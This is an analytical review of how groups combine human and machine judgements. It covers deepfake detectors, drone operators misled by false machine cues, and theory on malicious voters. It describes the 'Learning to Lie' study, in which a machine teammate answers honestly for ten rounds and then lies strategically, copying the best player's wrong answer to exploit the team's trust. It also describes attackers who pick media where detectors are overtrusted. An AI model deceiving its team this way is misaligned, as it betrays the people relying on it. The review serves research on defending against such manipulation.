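*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared students with detectors in two studies. In the first, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half photographs and half generated by software. In the second, 1,901 students each watched 70 ten-second videos, half with an altered face. The table shows the better of the two detectors in each study, with log-odds weights calculated from the accuracies.

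| Voter | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called real | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, images | 97% | 97% | 97% | 3.48 |
| Average student, images | 31% | 67% | 49% | −0.04 |
| Detector, videos | 83% | 14% | 49% | −0.04 |
| Average student, videos | 50% | 75% | 63% | 0.53 |

On these figures, a group should ignore the students when it judges images and ignore the detector when it judges videos. The students mistook most generated faces for real ones, while the video detector classified nearly every video as fake. The other video detector was right only 39% of the time, although random guessing could produce that score on 70 videos.

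The difference between the detectors may be due more to their training than to the medium. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues chose image detectors known to pick up the traces left by this family of generators. Their video detectors had not been trained on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the collection that supplied the videos. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested the winner of that challenge on 50 videos from the same collection, and it classified 80% correctly. Their recruited participants were right 66% of the time, close to the students' 63%. A person's weight was therefore similar in both studies, while a detector's was either about zero or 1.39, depending on its training data.

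### Familiar and unfamiliar voices

An earlier study of speech shows the effect of unfamiliar material more directly. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people, about half of whom judged one clip at a time. The study measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine item. It is the same measure as the AUC in Phillips and colleagues' face-matching study, written as a percentage.

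Detectors trained on the same speakers and speech synthesiser as the test clips scored 100%, while those trained on other collections scored 25.3%. Individual listeners scored about 75%, and averaging all the listeners' answers to each clip raised this to about 95%. The synthesiser was already dated in 2023, and each language had only one speaker, so a crowd may do worse on today's synthetic voices.

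An AUROC of 25.3% is worse than guessing. In about three out of four pairs, the unfamiliar detector rated the genuine clip as more suspicious than the fake. A negative weight would reverse the detector's scores and give an AUROC of 74.7%, about as good as a single listener. But the group could justify that weight only if it knew that the detector makes the same error on the clips the group is judging.

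AUROC is also not enough to set a detector's weight, because it measures how well the detector ranks items, while the detector's vote depends on the threshold that separates "fake" from "real". If unfamiliar recordings raise every score, the detector may rank them as well as before even though it now calls them all fake. The log-odds weight requires the detector's accuracy at the threshold in use.

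### Newer detectors

Later detectors have the same weakness. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected images, audio and videos that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Nine freely available detectors scored between 43% and 63% AUROC on this material, compared with between 87% and 100% on the collections their developers used. The December 2024 versions of the best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure may be too high, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

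Audio studies often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it raises false alarms. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a rate of 24.84% on voices from unfamiliar synthesisers, 29.9 times the rate on familiar ones. The detector's correct log-odds weight therefore falls from 4.78 to 1.11. *SynSFX* (2026), which covers fake sound effects, tested unfamiliar fakes and unfamiliar genuine recordings separately and found that the fakes caused most of the failures. When both were unfamiliar, two detectors had equal error rates of 32% and 37%. *AUDETER* (2025) found that detectors' accuracy also varied with the source of the real speech.

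Frequent retraining helps detectors. The company BitMind runs a competition that rewards some participants for supplying new fakes and others for detecting them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested successive versions of the company's detector on fakes from generators that its oldest version had not trained on. AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for videos. Both researchers work for BitMind, but they also report that the detector caught only 24% of the fakes among Chandra and colleagues' videos when its threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine videos as fake.

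Those two rates justify very different weights for the detector's two answers. A "fake" is strong evidence, with a weight of ln(0.24/0.01), or 3.18. A "real" has a weight of only ln(0.99/0.76), or 0.26, and is very weak evidence because the detector also calls 76% of fakes "real".

### An outdated weight in a vote

Suppose a group has measured a detector's accuracy at 95% and given it a weight of 2.94. Five people also vote, each right 65% of the time and each with a weight of 0.62. Their combined weight is 3.10, so they can outvote the detector only if all five disagree with it. If errors are independent, the group is right 95.1% of the time.

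Then a new kind of fake appears, on which the detector is right only 40% of the time. Its correct weight is now ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, but the group still uses 2.94. It is right in two situations:

- The detector is right and at least one person agrees with it: 0.40 × (1 − 0.35⁵) = 39.8%.
- The detector is wrong and all five people are right: 0.60 × 0.65⁵ = 7.0%.

The group's accuracy is therefore 46.8%, while a majority of the five people alone would be right 76.5% of the time. Keeping the old weight makes the group less accurate than the people alone once the detector's accuracy falls below about 74%, which is still well above chance.

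The detector's correct weight of −0.41 would not change any of this group's decisions, because its magnitude is less than one person's weight and five people cannot tie. Rounding it up to zero, as a precaution against an adversary who exploits negative weights, therefore does not affect the decisions here. In a group of four, a negative weight would break ties against the detector, which would help only as long as the detector was wrong more often than right.

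The example assumes that people's accuracy stays at 65%, but it can fall, so their weights can also be out of date. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, found that people were worse at detecting fake videos when fakes were rare, clips lasted only two seconds, the picture was poor or the viewer had a second task. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right 51% of the time, which justifies a weight of only 0.04. A group that measured its members' accuracy in a quiet test and then relied on their casual impressions would therefore have the wrong weights for its members as well as its detectors.

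People's confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people were overconfident by 12 to 13 percentage points on two collections of videos. When they judged the same videos again after learning the answers, their accuracy rose only moderately because some people changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Crowds that see the detector's prediction

In their main experiment, Groh and colleagues tested 9,492 participants, 304 of whom they had recruited and paid. Participants watched a video, moved a slider to show how sure they were that it was fake or real, saw the detector's estimated probability, and could then change their answer. The 50 main videos showed unknown actors, so participants had little to judge by except the picture.

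| Judge | Accuracy on the 50 videos |
|---|---|
| Recruited individual, alone | 66% |
| Recruited individual, after seeing the prediction | 73% |
| Average of recruited participants' answers | 76% |
| Average of all other participants' answers | 80% |
| Average of other participants who saw at least 10 videos | 86% |
| Detector | 80% |

Seeing the prediction made individuals more accurate, but still less accurate than the detector alone. The crowd gained more. When Groh and colleagues averaged the revised answers, the result separated real from fake better at every threshold than either the detector or the average of the original answers. This experiment supplied one of the ten datasets on which Berger and colleagues found separate judgements more accurate than judgements made with advice.

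The crowd and the detector seem to have made largely unrelated mistakes. Both failed on only two of the 50 videos, about as many as we would expect if their errors were independent. But 50 videos are too few to establish the detector's weight. On all 4,000 test videos in the challenge it was right 65% of the time, which justifies a weight of 0.62 instead of 1.39.

The detector's prediction was a common cue, like the machine alerts that teams of drone operators share. It raised people's scores, which combined correctness and confidence, by an average of 10.4% on the 40 videos that the detector judged correctly, but lowered them by an average of 2.7% on the ten where it was wrong or undecided. The largest drop was 18%, on a blurry fake that the detector rated only 28% likely to be fake.

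The effect was larger for two deepfakes of political leaders, Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. Participants could consider whether these men would speak English or say such things, and most did better than the detector. The detector was trained on face swaps, and Groh and colleagues suspect that it failed because these videos had altered lip movements instead. It gave the Kim video a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin video 8%. After participants saw these figures, the share who recognised the fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

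Seeing the prediction for the Kim video reduced the chance that a majority of five randomly chosen participants would be right from 61% to 22%. Hiding the prediction would not have been enough to protect the group if the group had then counted it as a confidence-weighted vote. A 2% probability that the video was fake has a log-odds weight of 3.89 in favour of "real", more than the combined weight of the five people in the earlier example.

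### Remedies and what they assume about the attacker

A group could learn separate weights for images, videos and audio. This works if the attacker's fakes resemble the ones the group used to measure accuracy, but different tests of the same medium can give very different weights. Based on Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' results, a group would give an image detector a weight of 3.48 and a video detector a weight of about zero. The best commercial detectors in Chandra and colleagues' test would get 1.52 for images and 1.27 for videos. An attacker who knows the weights can also choose the medium where the group overtrusts its detector.

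Testing the detector on fresh fakes addresses the cause more directly. Twenty labelled examples of a new kind of fake are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 95% from one of 40%. A detector that was still 95% accurate would almost certainly get at least 14 right, and one that had fallen to 40% would do so less than 1% of the time. If new fakes make up only a tenth of the test items, overall accuracy falls only to 89.5%, and the group would need about 500 items to detect the drop as reliably. The group therefore has to know which generators attackers are using and obtain examples from them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the standard audio collections contain nothing from the newest generators. BitMind's competition supplies new fakes within hours, but not from generators that attackers have kept private.

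Retraining detectors on the new fakes means measuring the weights again. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) found that training detectors on one new method often made them worse at recognising others. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that no finite dataset can cover the growing variety of generators and recording conditions, so some fakes will always be unfamiliar.

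The group can also lower the detector's weight when an item looks unfamiliar. The table again uses the example of five people and a detector that is right on 95% of familiar items and 40% of new ones.

| Detector's weight | People needed to overrule it | Group right, familiar items | Group right, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 5 | 95.1% | 46.8% |
| 1.66 | 4 | 92.0% | 63.5% |
| 0 | 3 | 76.5% | 76.5% |

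If an item has a 20% chance of being new, the detector's effective accuracy is 84% and its correct weight is 1.66. Lowering the weight to 1.66 improves the group's average accuracy when more than about 15% of items are new, and ignoring the detector is best when more than about 55% are new. The group needs an estimate of how likely each item is to be new, but it does not need to know how the attacker makes the fakes.

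The detector's confidence cannot provide that estimate, as its scores for the Kim and Putin videos show. People can see or hear some signs that material is unfamiliar to the detector, such as background music, which Chandra and colleagues found lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18%. A careful attacker will avoid such signs, or save a new method for one important decision so that unfamiliar items remain rare.

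A group that knows which mistake the attacker wants can make a smaller correction. An attacker who wants a fake to pass needs the detector to answer "real", but BitMind's video figures give that answer a weight of only 0.26, too little to overturn any majority of the five people. The same figures give "fake" a weight of 3.18, enough to overrule all five. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording could therefore try to re-record or compress it until the detector called it fake. If the group expects that attack, it should lower the weight of "fake" instead.

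## Drone operators who all see the same false machine cue

The detector's wrong prediction for the Kim video misled people before anyone counted its vote. Two virtual-reality experiments with drone operators isolate this effect, because the machine in them has no vote and can affect a team only through the operators who see its answer.

In the first experiment of *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), operators watched the view from a drone flying over open country. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the machine classified it as a target and blue if not. Operators had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew that the machine made mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Each operator judged 150 objects in daylight and 150 in simulated night, the study's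 high-workload condition.

Baker and colleagues recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17. As in the face-recognition study, the teams existed only on a computer. They combined the stored answers into every possible team of two, four, six and eight, which gave 24,310 teams of eight. The table shows the teams' results at night.

| Judge | Cue right | Cue wrong | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
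| Average operator | ≈92.9% | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Team of eight, equal votes | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Team of eight, weights from stated confidence | ≈98.6% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Team of eight, brain signals alone | ≈96.1% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Team of eight, stated confidence and brain signals | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

The figures marked ≈ follow from the other two columns, which are consistent with each other only if the cue was wrong on about 17% of objects, or about 25 of the 150.

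### Why more operators did not help

When the cue was wrong, the average operator was right 43.5% of the time. The jury theorem implies that adding independent voters makes a group less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. A majority vote of eight independent voters at 43.5%, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 36.0% of the time.

The simulated teams did slightly better than that, at 42.6%, which suggests that their votes moved together, not that they resisted the false cue. If a false cue fooled every operator on 56.5% of objects and nobody on the rest, a team of any size would be right 43.5% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in voters who respond to a single message, such as an advertising campaign. Their votes shift together and add little independent information.

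Some operators resisted the false cue much better than others. The most accurate member of each team of eight was right 82.6% of the time on average when the cue was wrong, although picking the best member after seeing the results exaggerates that person's skill. A group that set log-odds weights from overall accuracy could easily have missed these operators. Someone who copied every marker would have been right on about 83% of objects and received a weight of 1.58, close to the average operator's 1.69. To distinguish operators who resist false cues from those who copy the machine, the group would need to know each person's accuracy on objects that the machine got wrong.

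### How much influence a majority can absorb

The drone task resembles the opinion-leader model, with the machine as a leader who has no vote and whom each operator copies with probability π. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove that a large enough group still finds the right answer if

π < Δp / (Δp + 1)

Here Δp is the margin by which people's own judgements favour the right answer over any other, averaged over the group. On a yes-or-no question, people who are right with probability p have a Δp of 2p − 1.

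When the leader is wrong, a person who copies with probability π and otherwise judges correctly with probability p is right with probability (1 − π)p. The majority of a large group is right if this exceeds one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is 28.6% if people judge correctly 70% of the time and 44.4% if they do so 90% of the time. Even perfect judges must copy less than half the time. Below the limit, the majority is right even if a malicious leader knows the right answer and always gives the wrong one.

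However, a majority vote needs many more people to offset this influence. The table assumes that people are right 70% of the time on their own, that their own judgements are independent, and that the leader is always wrong.

| Chance of copying | Each person right | People needed for a 90% accurate majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 9 |
| 10% | 63% | about 25 |
| 20% | 56% | about 115 |
| 28.6% or more | 50% or less | no number is enough |

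With 20% copying, a team of eight is right only 63% of the time. Karge and colleagues' general formula for group size is more conservative, and in the third row it guarantees 90% accuracy only for groups of at least 320 people.

Votes may be only weakly correlated even when people copy the leader dangerously often. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two people's votes is π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. At the limit of π = 28.6%, the correlation is only 0.08.

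*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the jury theorem can fail even when the leader's opinions are reliable. Once copying exceeds the limit, a large majority repeats the leader's answer. If the leader is right 95% of the time, the group cannot be right more often than that, however many people join it.

The drone results allow a rough estimate of π. In the model, a person's accuracy is π + (1 − π)p when the leader is right and (1 − π)p when the leader is wrong, so π is the difference between the two. For the average operator, that difference is 92.9 − 43.5, or about 49 percentage points. By the same equations, the operators' own accuracy, p, is about 86%, and the limit on π at that accuracy is 42%. On this estimate, the operators copied too often for a team of any size to correct a false cue. The estimate assumes that all operators copied equally often, that true and false cues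 were equally persuasive, and that the objects were equally hard in both cases.

### Votes from brain signals

Baker and colleagues argue that brain activity recorded before an operator responds can be unaffected by a false cue. They trained a separate decoder for each operator, using activity from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after. In the "brain signals alone" teams, each member's vote was their decoder's answer, weighted by its confidence.

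Whether a team should use these votes depends on how often the cue is wrong, because nobody knows at the time which cues are false. Based on the figures in the table, weighting votes by brain signals alone is more accurate than equal votes if more than about 10% of cues are false, but more accurate than weighting by both brain signals and stated confidence only if more than about 40% are false. In the experiment, where about 17% were false, weighting by both was the most accurate overall.

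The evidence for these figures is much weaker than its volume suggests. Baker and colleagues cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions and report a t-statistic of 244.7 for the advantage of brain signals over equal votes. But 17 people can form only two teams of eight that share no members, and each operator belongs to 47% of all possible teams of eight. The false-cue results come from about 430 individual answers to about 25 objects, so the gap of 25.7 points between the two rules equals six or seven objects. Simulating more teams from the same answers cannot show whether the result would hold for other operators or objects.

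The decoder's confidence is also a doubtful basis for weights. On false-cue trials, stated confidence had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.158), while brain-signal confidence had a negative one (−0.236). Baker and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the brain signals supply separate information. It is unclear whether the negative correlation is with the decoder's accuracy or the operator's. If it is with the decoder's, the rule gave more weight to answers that were more often wrong, and counting the decoders' answers equally might have worked better.

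According to the paper's methods, the decoder predicts whether the operator's answer is *correct*, but the team rule uses its output as "target" or "non-target". Converting one into the other requires the operator's answer, which the decoder would keep if it predicts "correct" and reverse otherwise. The paper does not explain this step. If the conversion works this way, the votes depend on the button press, so "brain signals alone" is the wrong name for them.

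The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the mechanism. In one, the decoder at night relies on signs of mental effort at the front of the head and unstable activity over the motor cortex. In the other, it relies almost entirely on visual signals from farther back, about 0.27 seconds after the marker appears, and avoids the frontal signals because the false cue has corrupted them. Both accounts compare night with daylight instead of false cues with true ones, so neither can show that the decoder adapted to deception. The operators' averaged brain responses provide better evidence, because they still distinguished targets from non-targets when they followed a false cue. This suggests that some useful information survives, but it doesn't establish how well a decoder could recover it from one response.

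### An instant cue and a delayed one

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a false cue does less harm if it arrives later. All the objects appeared at night. The marker showed the machine's answer at once in half of the blocks and after a delay in the other half. The team figures here weight answers by response time, so faster answers count for more.

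| | Instant cue | Delayed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Machine's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| False cues in 150 objects | about 33 | about 15 |
| Average operator, cue right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Average operator, cue wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Team of four, cue wrong | Not reported | 85.85% |
| Team of eight, cue wrong | 74.15% | 100% |

By the same calculation as before, operators copied the instant cue about 37% of the time, which is almost exactly the limit for operators of their estimated ability. They copied the delayed cue about 29% of the time, well below the 42% limit for that cue.

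Baker and colleagues conclude that an instant cue causes "blind compliance", whereas a delay gives operators time to form their own impression. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of accuracy, because the delayed cue came from a more accurate machine. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, review studies in which people trusted a machine more as its accuracy rose, so false cues from the delayed machine, which was 90% accurate, might be expected to mislead more people. However, the two conditions also used different numbers of false cues, and the objects with false cues may not have been equally difficult. Measuring the effect of timing would require comparing instant and delayed cues from machines of equal accuracy.

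Baker and colleagues attribute the recovery of the delayed-cue teams to less correlated errors, but they do not report the correlation, and the team results also need another explanation. If operators were each right 61.1% of the time and their errors were fully independent, a team of eight with equal votes would be right only 73% of the time. Equal voting could not produce a score of 100%, because on average six or seven of the 17 operators were wrong about each object, so many teams would contain more wrong answers than right ones.

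The response-time weights may explain the difference. Operators who answered within 0.9 seconds did so before the delayed cue appeared, and the rule gave these quick answers the most weight. With an instant cue, even the quickest operators had already seen the machine's answer. If so, the teams' apparent recovery from the false cue came largely from members who answered before seeing it. Alternatively, answers given after the deadline may have lowered the operators' individual scores but been left out of the team vote. The paper doesn't report the share of answers that came before the cue or the results with equal votes, and either would help show which explanation is right.

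Adding brain signals raised the instant-cue teams of eight to 81.77% and the delayed-cue teams of four to 92.79%. For each operator, the software chose the part of the session and the range of response times in which the brain signals were easiest to classify. If that choice used the test objects, it would inflate these figures. The second paper reports exactly the same number, sex and average age of participants as the first but does not state whether they were the same people, so its evidence may not come from a new group.

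### Judging before the cue appears

If operators commit to their answers before they see the cue, the machine cannot change those answers. The group can then count the machine's answer separately, so a machine error enters the decision once instead of through every operator.

Suppose eight operators are each right 86% of the time, as the estimate from the first experiment suggests, and the machine is right 83% of the time. Each operator has a log-odds weight of 1.82 and the machine has 1.58, so a false vote from the machine can decide the outcome only if the operators split four to four. If the operators' errors are independent, the group is right on about 98% of the objects that the machine gets wrong, compared with 42.6% in the experiment. The true figure would probably be lower, because poor light makes the same objects hard for everyone. The 86% is also uncertain, because neither experiment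 included objects without a cue.

Hiding the machine's answer can make individuals less accurate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people who saw advice from three machines usually became more accurate, whether or not the machines agreed. A group can still use the hidden answer by counting it as a vote. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule in which a person and a machine each judge a case, and a second person decides if they disagree. In six datasets, the rule was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Their calculations also show that the rule cannot beat both the machine and the human majority when people and machine make nearly identical decisions. Showing people the machine's answer first would move their decisions closer to the machine's.

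Asking for a first judgement doesn't help if the group later discards it. In the ranking model by Karge and colleagues, only the revised judgements count, so the machine still has its full influence. Fan and colleagues find that the few studies of attacks that include people mostly assume that people judge independently of the machine, and so overlook this influence.

Recording both judgements would let a group measure the influence directly. The share of people who switch to the machine's answer after first disagreeing with it is an estimate of π. If people are right 70% of the time alone and more than 28.6% of those who disagree switch, the group cannot rely on a majority of the revised votes to correct the machine, however large the group is. It should count the first votes instead.

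## A trivia team whose machine member earns trust and then lies

In the drone experiments, a false cue changed people's answers. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which people committed to their answers before they saw the machine's, so the machine could not change them. It could still do harm by changing how much each answer counted. People, rather than a formula, set these weights in every round, based on what they had seen of one another so far.

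### The game and its score

The players were 75 university students in 25 teams of three, each with a machine as its fourth member. A team played 25 rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. The players choose an easy, medium or hard trivia question.
2. Each player answers alone and reports a level of confidence.
3. The players see the machine's answer and discuss the question by chat. Each of them then divides a fixed number of influence points among all four members, including themselves.
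4. The players learn the correct answer and their score.

The team's score is the total influence that the players gave to members who were right. Suppose three players each have 100 points of influence to divide, and only the machine and one player, Ana, are right. If the players give the machine 50, 40 and 30 points and Ana 20, 10 and 40, the team scores 190 out of a possible 300.

The team loses 40% of its points if 40% of the weight is on a wrong answer, whereas in a weighted vote this would do no harm if the other 60% were on the right one. The score also rewards players for concentrating their influence. A player who expects the machine to be right 75% of the time and each person 42% of the time can expect 50 points from splitting the weight equally and 75 from giving it all to the machine.

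Those accuracies are close to the real ones. In the first ten rounds, the machine was honest and had a fixed accuracy of 75%. The paper breaks down accuracy by difficulty for 375 rounds, the number 15 teams would play, and its figures imply that people were right about 42% of the time in the honest phase. The machine was by far the best member, so players had good reason to rely on it. In one team's chat, a player picked one of two English counties "only because AI" had named it. Musaffar and colleagues then made the machine adversarial for the last fifteen rounds without telling the players.

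### Trust as a count of successes and failures

One of the study's two models of trust comes from psychology. It treats a player's trust in another member as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f)

n_s and n_f are the numbers of times the member has been right and wrong, and w_s and w_f measure how strongly the player reacts to each. The average of this distribution is (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f). The model then scales each player's trust values for the four members so that they add up to 1, and each scaled value is that member's share of the player's points.

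How much trust the machine loses after an error depends on its earlier record. The table assumes that players react equally to successes and failures, with w_s and w_f both equal to 1.

| Record before the error | Average trust before | Average trust after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 0 wrong | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7 points |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 75.0% | 69.2% | 5.8 points |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 79.4% | 78.6% | 0.8 points |

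The second row resembles the machine's position after the ten honest rounds. If each player has been right four times out of ten, average trust in each of them is 41.7%, so the machine gets 37.5% of the influence. One error lowers its share only to 35.6%. If it then lies in every round, it takes about ten lies before the players trust it less than they trust one another. Players who react three times as strongly to failures would start with less trust in the machine (56.3%), which would fall by 8.9 percentage points after the first lie.

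A player who remembers only recent rounds is harder to exploit this way. If the player remembers five rounds, five lies in a row erase the machine's good reputation, but five honest answers then fully restore it.

In the Beta model, a good record reduces the effect of later errors on trust, but the model predicted how these players would divide their points less accurately than assuming equal shares did. A small neural network that used the members' accuracy over the last five rounds predicted the division best. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie*, the psychological model "does not lag too far behind".

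### When a lie pays

An adversary who controls the machine faces a trade-off in each round. Lying loses the team points now but lowers the influence of every later lie, while answering truthfully helps the team now but preserves the machine's influence for later.

In the example, a lie in round 11 makes the team lose the 112.5 points it would have scored from the machine's share. Compared with a true answer, it also lowers the machine's influence in the next round by about 7 points out of 300. Even if the machine lost that much influence in each of the 14 remaining rounds, the total would be about 103 points. That is less than the damage from lying at once, so the adversary has little reason to wait when trust falls slowly.

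Musaffar and colleagues had software make this calculation in every round, using one of the two models to predict how the players would respond. When the machine lied, it repeated the answer of the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong. This deliberately correlates the machine's errors with that player's. Players who treat agreement between their two best members as strong evidence give the wrong answer more weight, and the machine's error looks like one that a good player could make.

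### What the two attacks did

Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's average score in the last fifteen rounds with its average in the first ten. Their 2025 paper, *Learning to Lie*, shows the size of the fall only in charts. The percentages below come from an unofficial online summary of the paper, so they are less certain than the p-values.

| Model of trust behind the attack | Teams | Fall in score | p-value |
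|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (Beta) | 12 | 15% | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 13 | 24% | below 0.01 |

Only the neural-network attack had a statistically significant effect. With 12 teams, the result for the psychological attack is compatible with moderate harm or none. The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), but they differed in more than their models of trust. The psychological attack planned for the whole game, while the neural-network attack looked five rounds ahead. The psychological attack's objective also included a term for the machine's ratio of right to wrong answers, which the neural-network attack's lacked.

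Players lost faith in the machine. The influence they gave to its chosen answer fell steadily under the neural-network attack (p < 0.001) and weakly under the psychological attack. This measure includes points given to any player who chose the same answer, so part of the decline may come from players giving fewer points to a teammate. Players did not learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the players' accuracies may have been too similar to tell apart, or that the best player's reputation may also have suffered when the machine's lies matched that player's answers.

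Harder questions do not explain the fall in scores, because players chose almost the same mix of difficulties in both phases and their own accuracy rose slightly, to about 45%. But the study had no control group whose machine stayed 75% accurate for all 25 rounds, so we cannot tell how scores would have changed without the attack. If players normally get better at dividing their influence, for example, comparing the two phases understates the damage.

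The experiment also lacks a comparison with teams that have no machine. In the worked example, the team scores about 54% of the available points while the machine is honest. If the machine left and the players divided their points equally, they would score 42%, a fall of about 23%. That is close to the larger of the two reported falls. The experiment therefore shows that teams do worse when a good member turns against them, but not that they do worse than they would have without that member. To show that strategic lying matters, the experiment would also need a comparison with a machine that lied equally often but at random.

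### Language models with the same task

Musaffar and colleagues then had four language models divide the influence points. The researchers gave the models each member's record, the players' chat and everyone's answers, but not the question, since the models might have been able to answer it. Over the full game, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly more than the human teams, while GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly less.

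All four models scored significantly lower in the adversarial rounds, although their instructions included a warning, which the players did not get, that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Scores fell most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suspect that an early mistake grows as such a model reasons further, but they note that these two had the highest scores before the attack, so their scores had more room to fall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

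The chat was more useful to GPT-4o-mini than the record of right and wrong answers. Its score hardly changed when it saw only the last three rounds instead of the whole history, but it did noticeably better with the chat than without it. The discussion evidently contained signs of who was right that the record did not.

### A fixed penalty for every error

Computer scientists have studied the same problem without assuming anything about trust. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives every member a starting weight of 1. The group follows the answer with the most weight, learns the correct answer, and multiplies each wrong member's weight by a fixed factor β, such as one half. These weights change as the group makes decisions, unlike weights fitted by regression to a finished record.

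They prove a limit on the group's mistakes that holds for any sequence of questions and answers, including one that an adversary chooses. For four members and halving, the argument is short:

1. The total weight starts at 4. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on wrong answers. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total.
2. After M group mistakes, the total is therefore at most 4 × (3/4)^M.
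3. If the best member has made m mistakes, its weight is (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that.
4. So (1/2)^m ≤ 4 × (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41m + 4.82.

The group therefore makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as its best member, plus 4.8. The best member is the one with the fewest mistakes at the end, and nobody needs to know in advance who that will be.

The 4.8 is added only once, for mistakes made while finding out whom to trust. It is a fifth of a 25-round game and negligible over 10,000 decisions, but the factor of 2.4 applies however long the group continues. Littlestone and Warmuth largely remove that factor with a randomised version, in which the group follows one member drawn at random with probability proportional to weight. With n members, the expected number of mistakes is at most (m·ln(1/β) + ln n)/(1−β). The last column uses the β that minimises this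 limit, and choosing it requires a rough idea of m beforehand.

| Decisions | Best member's mistakes | Limit with halving | Limit on expected mistakes, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 (12%) | 12 (48%) | 6.9 (28%) |
| 25 | 6 (24%) | 19 (76%) | 11.0 (44%) |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,209 (12%) | 538 (5.4%) |
| 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 6,028 (60%) | 2,584 (25.8%) |

The randomised group is almost as accurate as its best member over thousands of decisions, whatever the others do, but even a member that is right 76% of the time guarantees very little over 25 decisions. The trivia teams were in a worse position because a player who was right 42% of the time would make 14 or 15 mistakes in 25 rounds. The halving limit for that many mistakes is about 40, which is more than the number of questions.

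A fixed penalty can also give a machine more weight than people do. Suppose again that the machine has made two errors in ten rounds and each player has made six. With halving, the machine's weight is 16 times a player's, which makes it decisive. Under the Beta model, any two players who agree can outvote it. If the machine then lies in every round and the players stay 42% accurate, it remains decisive for about six rounds under halving. Both rules rank members by their number of errors, so with either rule the machine loses its lead over a typical player after about ten lies. A milder penalty would have given the machine less weight at the start of the attack.

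Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version for groups whose best member changes. No weight can fall below a set minimum, so a member that did badly at first can recover quickly. The limit on the group's mistakes is based on the total mistakes of whichever member was best in each period, plus an amount for each change. This version fits the trivia game, in which the machine was best for ten rounds and a player was best afterwards. However, a lying machine can also recover quickly if it starts telling the truth.

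### An adversary who watches its own weight

Two theoretical papers study how much one malicious member can harm a group that uses this kind of rule. In both, the group has one honest member, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious member, who always knows the correct answer. The group's prediction is the weighted average of their answers, and its loss is the distance between that prediction and the truth.

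*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) proves that lying every time is close to optimal over a long game if the malicious member must fix its whole sequence of answers in advance. The group soon ignores a constant liar, and the group's average loss approaches the honest member's error rate, 1 − μ, which is 30% when μ is 0.7.

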